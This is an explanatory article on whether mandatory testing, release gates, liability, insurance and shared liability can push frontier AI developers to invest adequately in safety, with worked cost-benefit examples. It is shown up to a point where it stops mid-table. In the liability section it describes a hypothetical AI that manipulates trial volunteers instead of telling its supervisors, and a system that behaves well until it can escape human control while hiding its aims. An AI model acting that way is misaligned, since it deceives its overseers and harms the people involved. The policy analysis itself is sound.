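# Can external oversight make AI developers invest enough in safety?

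## Why developers may spend too little on safety

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. Frontier developers, the small number of companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, decide how much of that work to do. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for the same customers, and their decisions affect people who have no say in them. Since at least 2019, researchers have argued that this leads companies to do less for safety than society would want. Much of the debate over AI regulation is about whether outside pressure could correct that.

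### What safety costs a developer

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a developer accepts to lower the risk of harm from its AI. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The recurring items are tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on the released product and internal accountability. The tests include red-teaming, in which a team acts as an attacker to find weaknesses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds two items that would not appear in a budget, which are willingness to delay a release until there is evidence of safety and willingness to abandon a project that cannot meet the safety standard. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, which is an early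 and unusually complete argument for expecting developers to invest too little in safety.

Safety research needs the same chips as everything else a developer does. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among research into stronger models, research into safer ones, and paying customers. His starting split of 50, 5 and 45 per cent is an assumption, not a description of any actual company, but the conflict is real. Anthropic has told investors that it directs its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", and that demand has historically exceeded what it had. Using a chip for safety research therefore means serving fewer customers or developing stronger models more slowly. Gan also notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent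 AI, and that a group of scientists called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Judging whether a company spends enough on safety requires a standard, which percentages like these don't provide. Economists usually compare the costs and benefits of spending slightly more. By this standard, safety spending is adequate once another dollar would reduce expected harm to society (the harm multiplied by its probability) by less than a dollar. A company can therefore overspend, and an adequate level will normally leave some risk.

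External oversight is scrutiny, backed by consequences, from parties the developer does not control, such as regulators, courts, insurers, licensed auditors and the public. Anthropic's corporate structure may change what the company does, but it is still a form of self-governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust of financially disinterested members can elect a majority of the board, while the co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue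 humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes if and when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Other arrangements involve a real outsider with little power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built around mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before a model is released. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The test would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

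### Why the spending may fall short

Companies in most industries have their own reasons to make products safe. According to Askell and colleagues, customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators add penalties. If markets worked well and everyone knew the expected harm of a product, a company would spend the right amount on safety without prompting. AI doesn't meet these conditions well, because few buyers can judge how safe a neural network is, and a bad failure could hurt many people who never bought anything.

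Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with cars, where faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Similarly, when an AI model helps someone make fake sexual images of a real person, the victim bears the harm, and neither the developer's costs nor the product's price reflects it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give this example in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries. They class the problem as a market failure and describe a possible mismatch between companies' incentives and the level of risk reduction that would be best for society. They write that private incentives to invest in safety weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to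 a source.

The review shows that a broad group of experts agree the mechanism is plausible. Its wording is cautious ("may" appears throughout), and it does not estimate how large the shortfall is. By design, it does not recommend policies.

Company disclosure also focuses on risks to investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the company's prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is no breach of duty, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. Chakravorti argues that AI therefore needs a second kind of prospectus.

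In principle, a court could correct this by making the developer pay its victims, but a company can lose only what it has. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an illustration from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. The company's owners could never bear most of that loss, so the prospect of it cannot influence them. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and an article in Lawfare explains that the victims bear the unpaid remainder.

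Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand in October 2026 at $131 billion, which would cover less than 3 per cent of the damage in Ball's story. Insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

Both of these problems would exist even if there were only one AI company. Competition adds another, because safety work takes time. Askell and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" in which one company cuts back on safety work to move faster, and rivals who see themselves losing ground do the same. If they all do it, their ranking ends up about where it started and every product is more dangerous. The companies would prefer that nobody cut back, but none can bring that about alone. Bengio and colleagues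 give an everyday example, in which a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this argument. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company told investors its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is not necessarily an admission. Still, the argument predicts a preference for rules that bind everyone. A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn,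 which the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) presented in June, analyzes this formally. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that firms may sometimes support regulation, since common constraints ease the pressure to keep pace at safety's expense.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research into the internal workings of AI models, said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives and constraints that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah, 2026). He was speaking in Vatican City on 25 May 2026, at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*. He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said that sincerity does not remove these influences, so AI needs people outside the incentives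 who pay close attention and will say hard things.

Olah is well placed to know that the pressures exist, though he did not say how often developers give in to them. He asked for "informed critics" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", which is less than external oversight as defined above, because a critic whom a company can safely ignore imposes no consequences on it.

The shortfall may be smaller than all this implies. Askell and colleagues stress that treating companies as pure profit-seekers gives a worst case, since the people who run and staff them care what their products do to the world. They also concede that being first may be worth little, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. That would also weaken the incentive to cut corners for speed. Drug companies, too, profit from reaching the market early, yet they have not raced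 to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces have made those companies bear more of the cost of failure. This suggests that oversight can help, but it gives no reason to expect enough spending on safety in an industry without oversight.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows how a limit on a company's possible losses affects how much it spends on safety. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not estimates for any real developer.

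Suppose that with no safety spending the chance of a disaster is *p*₀, and that spending *s* billion dollars cuts it to *p*₀·exp(−*s*/*k*). The constant *k* measures how expensive safety is: each *k* billion dollars cuts the remaining chance by about 63 per cent, so the first billion does more than the second. Whoever decides bears a loss of *L* billion if the disaster happens, and wants to keep the total of spending and expected loss as low as possible:

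*s* + *p*₀·exp(−*s*/*k*)·*L*

Spending should rise until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount:

*s*\* = *k*·ln(*p*₀·*L*/*k*)

The remaining chance is then *k*/*L*. If *p*₀·*L* is no greater than *k*, even the first dollar does not pay for itself, so the best amount to spend is zero.

Suppose *p*₀ is 1 per cent, *k* is 1, and the true loss to society is 5,000, or $5 trillion. The table shows what decision-makers would choose, in billions of dollars, if they differed only in how much of the loss they would bear.

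| Loss the decision-maker bears | Best spending | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (all of it) | 3.91 | 0.02% | 1.0 |
| 800 | 2.08 | 0.125% | 6.25 |
| 400 | 1.39 | 0.25% | 12.5 |
| 100 or less | 0 | 1% | 50 |

Spending $3.91 billion on safety would be best for society, but a company that can lose at most $400 billion would spend only $1.39 billion. It would stop there because one more dollar would save it less than a dollar, even though that dollar would save society about $12.50. Spending the missing $2.52 billion would remove $11.5 billion of expected harm.

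Comparing only the budgets also understates the difference. Society's budget is less than three times the company's, but disaster is more than twelve times as likely under the company's plan as under society's.

The example leaves out rivals and assumes that safety costs only money. Suppose instead that each dollar of safety work also delays the product enough to lose the company a dollar of business. Safety now costs the company twice as much, so the $400 billion company spends only $0.69 billion, and the remaining chance doubles to 0.5 per cent. If the delay loses three dollars of business for each dollar of safety work, the company spends nothing on safety. The amount society would prefer it to spend hardly changes, provided the rival picks up the lost business and serves those customers equally well. The formula also leaves out the danger from a careless company that overtakes a careful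 one, which the careful company's spending does nothing to reduce. Economists have built formal models of such races, and not all of them reach the same conclusion.

It also assumes that everyone knows the numbers, which nobody does. If the $400 billion company believes that the starting chance is 0.25 per cent rather than 1 per cent, it will spend nothing, even if that belief is sincere. Askell and colleagues list such overconfidence as a separate cause of underinvestment, and point out that a regulator who cannot measure the risk could as easily be too strict as too lax. Developers are in a poor position to correct themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Olah said at the Vatican that the models remain mysterious in important ways, even to those who train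 them.

The price of safety, *k*, is also uncertain. If safety work were ten times as expensive (*k* = 10), society's best spending would rise to $16.1 billion, because a large danger is still worth reducing even when doing so is expensive. The company's would fall to zero. With an initial expected loss of $50 billion, no value of *k* in this formula justifies spending more than $18.4 billion, which is the expected loss divided by *e*, or about 37 per cent of it. Gordon and Loeb proved a more general version for information security in 2002. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates their result, the best investment never exceeds that fraction of the expected loss under broad assumptions, and is often far below it.

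Such a ceiling makes sense only when the loss has a price, and some of the harms at issue may have none. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, argued that human extinction would mean losing all future welfare, which changes how one should treat even small probabilities (Australian Treasury, 2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless estimates how much would be worth giving up to avoid that loss, where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In its model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. The paper describes the current shortfall in safety investment as "colossal".

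The 10 per cent figure is what the planner would pay for a guarantee that the danger is gone, but no such guarantee is available. Safety research might not work, and the planner would spend less on it if the research is weak. The calculation does show that when a catastrophe cannot be undone, the amount a company could pay in damages is a very poor guide to what preventing it is worth.

People who accept much of this reasoning still disagree about the remedy. Some want governments to test frontier models before release, with the power to block those that fail. Others would make developers liable for the harm they cause, with insurers pricing the risk and licensed private inspectors checking it. Sceptics doubt that outsiders can know enough, or stay independent enough, to improve on what developers would do anyway, and some expect outside rules to make things worse. A fourth group thinks no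 amount of safety spending will be enough unless rules also limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

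## The case for mandatory testing and the power to block models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the US government to be able to stop companies like his from releasing a model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" would put people at risk however careful the others are. If he is right, a remedy has to apply even to the company least willing to adopt it, which voluntary commitments don't do.

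California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate, so a company could comply by following a weak plan. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

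### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic used to support only disclosure laws. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. By the time he wrote it, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft in the United States.

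Under this plan, an outside tester would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. This power would cover only those four dangers and would come with protections against political favouritism.

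Anthropic (2026) filled in many of the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which accompanied the essay. The rules would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator to review it. Fines for skipping evaluations or hiding incidents would grow with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue.

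A regulator could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or got too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

Anthropic left open who should have the final say. One of its options would make the regulator sue for every remedy, and its draft bill, which leaked in October, adopted that option. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The evaluators would certify their own fitness for the job. Anthropic's head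 of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June ideas into legal language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and was not reassured by it. If a company offers lawmakers a weak draft, they may pass a weak law even if the company would have accepted a stronger one.

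Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published six weeks later, is firmer. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined administrative process. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work.

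Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei had proposed these in September. He explained that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line from the essay quoted in Brittney Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. His two remaining principles concern the speed of development and include a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

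### A year at an imaginary company

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026, gives the government a larger role than Amodei's June plan did. Federal officials would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and carry out the inspections themselves, at least until there is a trustworthy private inspection industry. ARI also published a short story about how this would work at a fictional company called Unicorn AI.

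Unicorn is about to train a model with roughly four times the computing power at which the law applies. The blueprint sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training in the past year, so Unicorn's lawyers can tell that the law now covers the company. Within 60 days, Unicorn files a safety framework covering five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and systems acting outside human control. For each area, Unicorn explains how it tests, at what level of capability it will add safeguards, and when it will notify the government. The regulator checks the framework against the federal minimum and publishes it.

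A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners is then stationed at the developer, much as the Federal Reserve keeps supervisors inside the largest banks. They read internal test results and can see who raised a concern and what happened next. If a test that used to take six weeks now takes two, they can ask why.

In the story, Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it wants to use its new model internally. A separate team of specialists gets 30 days to test the model in a government-controlled environment, using methods Unicorn has never seen. They test a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, including tasks it has learned to refuse. They get further on cyberattack tasks than Unicorn's own testers did, far enough to cross a danger threshold in Unicorn's framework.

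The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Unicorn agrees to test more thoroughly and add safeguards. Meanwhile, it is not allowed to use the model, because its own published framework requires a halt at that threshold. The dispute lasts a few weeks. Some months later, the regulator makes the tougher cyber test mandatory for every covered developer and gives them 60 days to comply.

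Senior officials could order an immediate halt in response to dangers that the standards did not cover. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI wrote the story as an illustration, and its hardest assumption is that government testers find something the company missed. The 30-day limit is another weak point, because Unicorn may go ahead if the testers find nothing in time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised the CAISI deadline for the same reason. ARI lets the testers ask for more time, but only for cause and in writing.

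### What the company stands to lose

The $400 billion company in the opening example spent $1.39 billion on safety when left alone, while $3.91 billion would have been best for society. Suppose the law requires it to spend $3.91 billion. The company spends an extra $2.52 billion, but its own expected loss from a disaster falls from $1 billion to $0.08 billion. Complying therefore leaves it $1.61 billion worse off, which is the amount it would save by cheating.

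A release gate puts revenue at stake. If a blocked release costs the company $10 billion in lost business and inspectors catch a shortfall with probability *q*, cheating costs it 10*q* billion on average. Complying pays once

10*q* > 1.61, or *q* > 16 per cent.

The rule will still work if inspectors miss most violations, as long as a blocked release costs the company enough. If the loss is only $5 billion, inspectors must catch 32 per cent of violations. Fines work the same way, but a flat fine of $100 million would not deter this company even if detection were certain. This is a good argument for tying fines to revenue.

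Requiring companies to report incidents makes a shortfall in safety investment harder to hide. A company that has neglected its security can keep quiet about a theft of model weights, but under Anthropic's proposal it would have to tell the regulator within 15 days, and hiding the theft would be a separate offence. Anthropic's definition of an incident includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, includes any loss of control, so the regulator would hear about more near misses.

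Embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection more directly, since they see how the company works between formal tests. If the release test catches a shortfall 10 per cent of the time and the embedded evaluators independently catch it 8 per cent of the time, neither alone is enough to make complying worthwhile. Together they catch it about 17 per cent of the time, which is just enough.

Catching a company that underinvests in safety does little good if it faces no penalty. Amodei's September essay compares evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator whom a company has invited in can inform the public but cannot stop a release.

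A minimum standard also binds a company's rivals. Suppose, in a variant of the opening example, that every dollar a company spends on safety also loses it a dollar of business to faster competitors. With no standard, each company spends only $0.69 billion. If they all have to spend the same amount, none of them loses business by being careful, and all would be better off under a standard of $1.39 billion than under none. But the standard that is best for society, $3.91 billion, would leave each of them $1.30 billion worse off than having no standard. On these numbers, companies would sincerely ask for regulation and then lobby for a weak version of it.

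The common rule doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, either. A company that secretly cuts corners while its rivals comply takes business from them, so cheating is now worth $4.52 billion. To deter cheating, inspectors would have to catch it 45 per cent of the time rather than 16.

### Weak detection and wrong standards

The threat of a block deters the company less when the regulator is likely to miss a shortfall or lose in court. Under the leaked Anthropic bill, if the regulator found 25 per cent of shortfalls and won half its court cases, only 12.5 per cent of shortfalls would lead to a block, and the company would do better to cheat.

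Blocking compliant models does similar damage. If inspectors stop 30 per cent of models that fall short but also 20 per cent of those that comply, complying reduces the company's chance of being blocked by only ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 billion to the company, less than the $1.61 billion that compliance costs. ARI complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. That would be unfair, and a company that can't tell what would get its model approved also has little reason to spend money on getting approval. Clear criteria and protections against favouritism therefore help a gate work.

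The table compares several possible laws in the earlier, simpler version without rivals. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a blocked release still costs 10. The last two columns assume that the company obeys the law.

| Safety spending the law requires | Extra cost to the company | Detection needed | Remaining chance of disaster | Spending plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
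| None | none | none | 0.25% | 13.9 |
| 3.91 | 1.61 | 16.1% | 0.02% | 4.9 |
| 3.2 | 0.98 | 9.8% | 0.04% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 5.62 | 56.2% | 0.0003% | 8.0 |
| 3.91, of which 95% is useless | 3.72 | 37.2% | 0.25% | 17.6 |

If inspectors can catch only 10 per cent of shortfalls, a standard of 3.91 fails and the company goes back to spending 1.39. The company would still meet a standard of 3.2, which would achieve most of the benefit. A government with weak inspectors may therefore protect people better by setting a lower standard.

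In this example, even a rule requiring the company to spend $8 billion on safety, about twice the right amount, leaves society better off than no rule, provided the company obeys it. The example leaves out the benefits people lose when a useful model is released late or never, which is the usual objection to strict regulation.

The last row shows a more worrying problem, which Amodei describes from experience. He writes that with a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic has seen this more than once in its own voluntary policies, which are much easier to rewrite than a law. In the example, the company does the useless work, then adds enough useful work to reach the level it would have chosen anyway, so the danger stays the same and $3.72 billion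 is wasted. If the useless work instead replaces all its other safety work, the chance of disaster rises to 0.82 per cent, more than three times what it would be with no law.

A standard can also set the wrong threshold even when it measures the right thing. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed inspectors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Comparing total benefit with total risk does not show whether additional safety spending would be worthwhile. In the example, a model worth $100 billion to society would pass with no safety spending because its expected harm is $50 billion, even though spending $3.91 billion would remove $49 billion of that harm.

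### Going beyond the minimum

A single pass mark gives a company no reason to exceed it. If, in the example, the law required $2.5 billion in safety spending, the next dollar would save society about $4.10 but the company only 33 cents, so the company would spend no more. This objection holds for any fixed standard that is set too low, and supporters of binding rules have offered several answers.

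ARI would keep raising the standard. The regulator would review it regularly, drawing on what inspectors had learned and on the best methods any developer had shown to work, and could never reduce the margin of safety from one review to the next. A company that invents a better but costly safeguard may soon have to use it on every model, so it has some reason to hide the invention. However, its rivals would have to adopt the safeguard too, and examiners inside the company might notice it anyway.

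Amodei and ARI would also keep companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own. The example suggests that liability would add little here, because the company's 33 cents already reflects everything it could lose in court. Liability should help more with harms small enough for the company to pay for in full.

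Amodei's other answer is competition for staff. He says Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over. After a few people do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls such effects very strong. This is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and job candidates can reward only the practices they can see. Competition for staff could plausibly lead some companies to exceed a minimum standard, but it doesn't justify lowering that standard.

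### Models used only inside the company

Mandatory testing before release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers already use their own models to speed up their research, and ARI cites evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous levels of capability before the public has access to them. A release test could even make this problem worse, because a company could avoid the test by keeping a model that might fail in-house, and still use that model to build the next one.

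Earlier proposals left at least part of this gap open. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses its own model is not deploying it. The act would require developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither provision is a substitute for a routine test before internal use.

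ARI's answer is to count internal use as deployment, so Unicorn had to give 45 days' notice before its own staff could use the model. A block at that point delays a company in the race to build better models but doesn't take away immediate sales. If the race is close, the company may fear the delay as much as it would fear losing sales.

Internal gates are harder to enforce, however, because hardly anyone can see what happens on a company's own computers, whereas releases are public. If inspectors had a 1 per cent chance of discovering a secret violation, a block would have to cost the company in the example more than $160 billion to deter it. Internal gates therefore depend heavily on examiners inside the company. ARI would also make developers report every quarter how much of their AI research runs without people and how much of the output a person checks. In the Unicorn story, the examiners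 make their own estimates for comparison.

Neither kind of gate covers a model still in training. ARI would not require approval for training runs, though its emergency power could stop one. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block training if it posed an unacceptable risk. Blocking training could prevent a dangerous model from existing, and then nobody could steal it. But before training there is no model to test, so officials would have to rely on the company's risk assessment, the behaviour of its earlier models and the strength of its security.

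## The case for liability, insurance and private inspectors

Officials who decide whether a company may train or release a model need to know how dangerous it is, and the company usually knows more than they do. One response is to make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them work out how to prevent it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued for this in *Your AI Breaks It?* in 2024. Anthropic was then opposing a California safety bill, and Weil agreed with the company that regulators are badly placed to write detailed rules for problems nobody has solved. But while Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if they had fallen short of best practice, Weil wanted them to pay even if they had followed it, since the best practice known at the time might not be good enough.

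Other writers would give some of the regulator's work to private firms. Insurers would charge careless developers higher premiums, or licensed inspectors would certify careful ones. Either way, the firm estimating the risk would have a financial reason to do so accurately.

### Negligence and strict liability

In an ordinary US lawsuit over accidental harm, the victim has to prove negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Weil thinks this standard is too lenient on AI developers. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual tests and added the usual safeguards, but probably not whether it should have released a model it didn't understand. If criminals got round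 the safeguards and ran an enormous scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. He doubts that this would hold back useful models, because liability would deter developers only when a model's expected harm came close to its benefits. This argument is weaker if the developer collects only a small part of the benefits. A company that must pay for all the harm from a medical model but earns a fraction of what the cures are worth may hold back a model that society would want.

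Under a negligence rule, a company's safety spending depends on what a court counts as reasonable care. In the opening example, the company that can lose at most $400 billion spends $1.39 billion on safety under strict liability. Under negligence, it can avoid liability altogether by meeting the court's standard. If that standard is customary precautions costing $1 billion, the company spends exactly that, and a disaster is almost 50 per cent more likely than under strict liability.

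Negligence can also do better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a company's safety spending and expected loss total $2.39 billion, so it would spend up to that amount to be free of liability. It would therefore comply if a court required $2.3 billion of precautions, but if the court required the ideal $3.91 billion, the company would do better to ignore the standard and risk liability. The case for strict liability here therefore depends on Weil's prediction that courts would accept the industry's usual practice. The case is stronger for harms that a company can pay for in full, because strict liability then leads to the right level of spending without a court having to know what that level is.

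### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither rule gets the company to spend $3.91 billion, because a court can't take more than the company has. Weil proposes making the company pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and has trouble finding volunteers. Instead of telling its supervisors, it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those people, and he would add punitive damages based on the uninsurable catastrophe the company risked by deploying a system with such a fault.

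Suppose that in the opening example there are 1,000 such near misses for every disaster, and that safety work reduces both by the same proportion. Damages of $4.6 billion for each near miss would make the company act as if it bore the whole $5 trillion loss, and it would spend the full $3.91 billion on safety. If there were only ten near misses per disaster, a court could achieve almost the same effect by taking everything the company owned after any one of them, but that would mean bankrupting a $400 billion company over an incident that might have injured a few dozen people.

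According to Weil, the size of the harms that punitive damages can deter depends on how many near misses occur per catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm, but if there are ten, they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

American courts would have difficulty granting even the smaller awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, a near miss that did $10 million of damage might bring $90 million in punitive damages, about a fiftieth of the amount required in the example.

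A bigger problem is that the most dangerous systems may cause the fewest near misses. Weil points out that the system in his drug-trial example revealed its fault early, and that one that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Its developer would have paid no damages by then. Developers could also fix the faults that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying problem. Near-miss damages therefore look more promising for misuse, where small attacks will probably come before large ones, than for a system that hides its aims.

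### Making rivals share the bill

Charging the other developers is another way around the limit on what one company can lose. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for it, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. Friedman models this on the state funds that make insurance companies pay the claims of a failed competitor. More money would reach the victims, and every developer would have a reason to care how its rivals behave.

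Suppose the industry consists of five companies like the one in the example, so that together they can lose $2 trillion. The company that causes the disaster still loses only its own $400 billion, so the rule does not directly change what it wants to spend. But its four rivals now stand to lose $1.6 trillion. If the company stops at $1.39 billion of safety spending, another dollar would save the rivals about four dollars of expected loss, so they would gain by paying for more safety work or pressing the company to do it. If the five companies could bargain perfectly, the company's safety spending would rise to $3.00 billion and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.05 per cent.

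Friedman expects the bargaining to take the form of agreements on safety practices and outside audits, protected by an antitrust exemption in the law. He also expects companies to form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete for clients. Members with better safety practices would get more cover and pay less for it.

Friedman's rule could also encourage more safety research. Weil acknowledges that under ordinary liability, developers will underinvest in this research even if they expect to pay for the harm they cause, because anyone can use the results. Under Friedman's rule, a company that gives its rivals a better safety tool reduces its own exposure to liability.

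One objection is that companies will take more risks if others pay for part of the damage, which insurers call moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is that others pay only after the responsible company has lost everything. He is not sure this is wise, because the failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might end up with someone less scrupulous. He suggests alternatives, including payments that the company would have to repay over time.

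His method of dividing the bill has a weakness he doesn't address. Each company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. None of these changes when a company improves its safeguards, so a careful company would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. The pool may also shrink just when victims need it, because an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company. And as Friedman says, the scheme depends on courts finding someone liable.

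### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require each developer to carry enough insurance to pay for harm beyond its own means. In the example, suppose a policy pays up to $600 billion once the company's own $400 billion is gone. If the insurer sets the premium equal to its expected payout, the company bears the cost of a $1 trillion loss. Its best safety spending rises from $1.39 billion to $2.30 billion, and the remaining chance of disaster falls from 0.25 to 0.1 per cent.

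The company spends more on safety because the insurer then charges it less. The premium would be $1.5 billion at the old level of safety and is $0.6 billion at the new one. If the insurer charged every developer the same amount, the policy would give victims another $600 billion but would not change the company's spending. If the premium reflected only half of any change in risk, the company would spend $1.95 billion.

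The table compares these arrangements in billions of dollars. Nobody can recover more than $400 billion after a disaster, excluding the insurance policy and the payments by rivals.

| Arrangement | Safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, customary precautions cost 1 | 1.00 | 0.37% | 18.4 |
| Strict liability | 1.39 | 0.25% | 12.5 |
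| Strict liability and insurance, flat premium | 1.39 | 0.25% | 12.5 |
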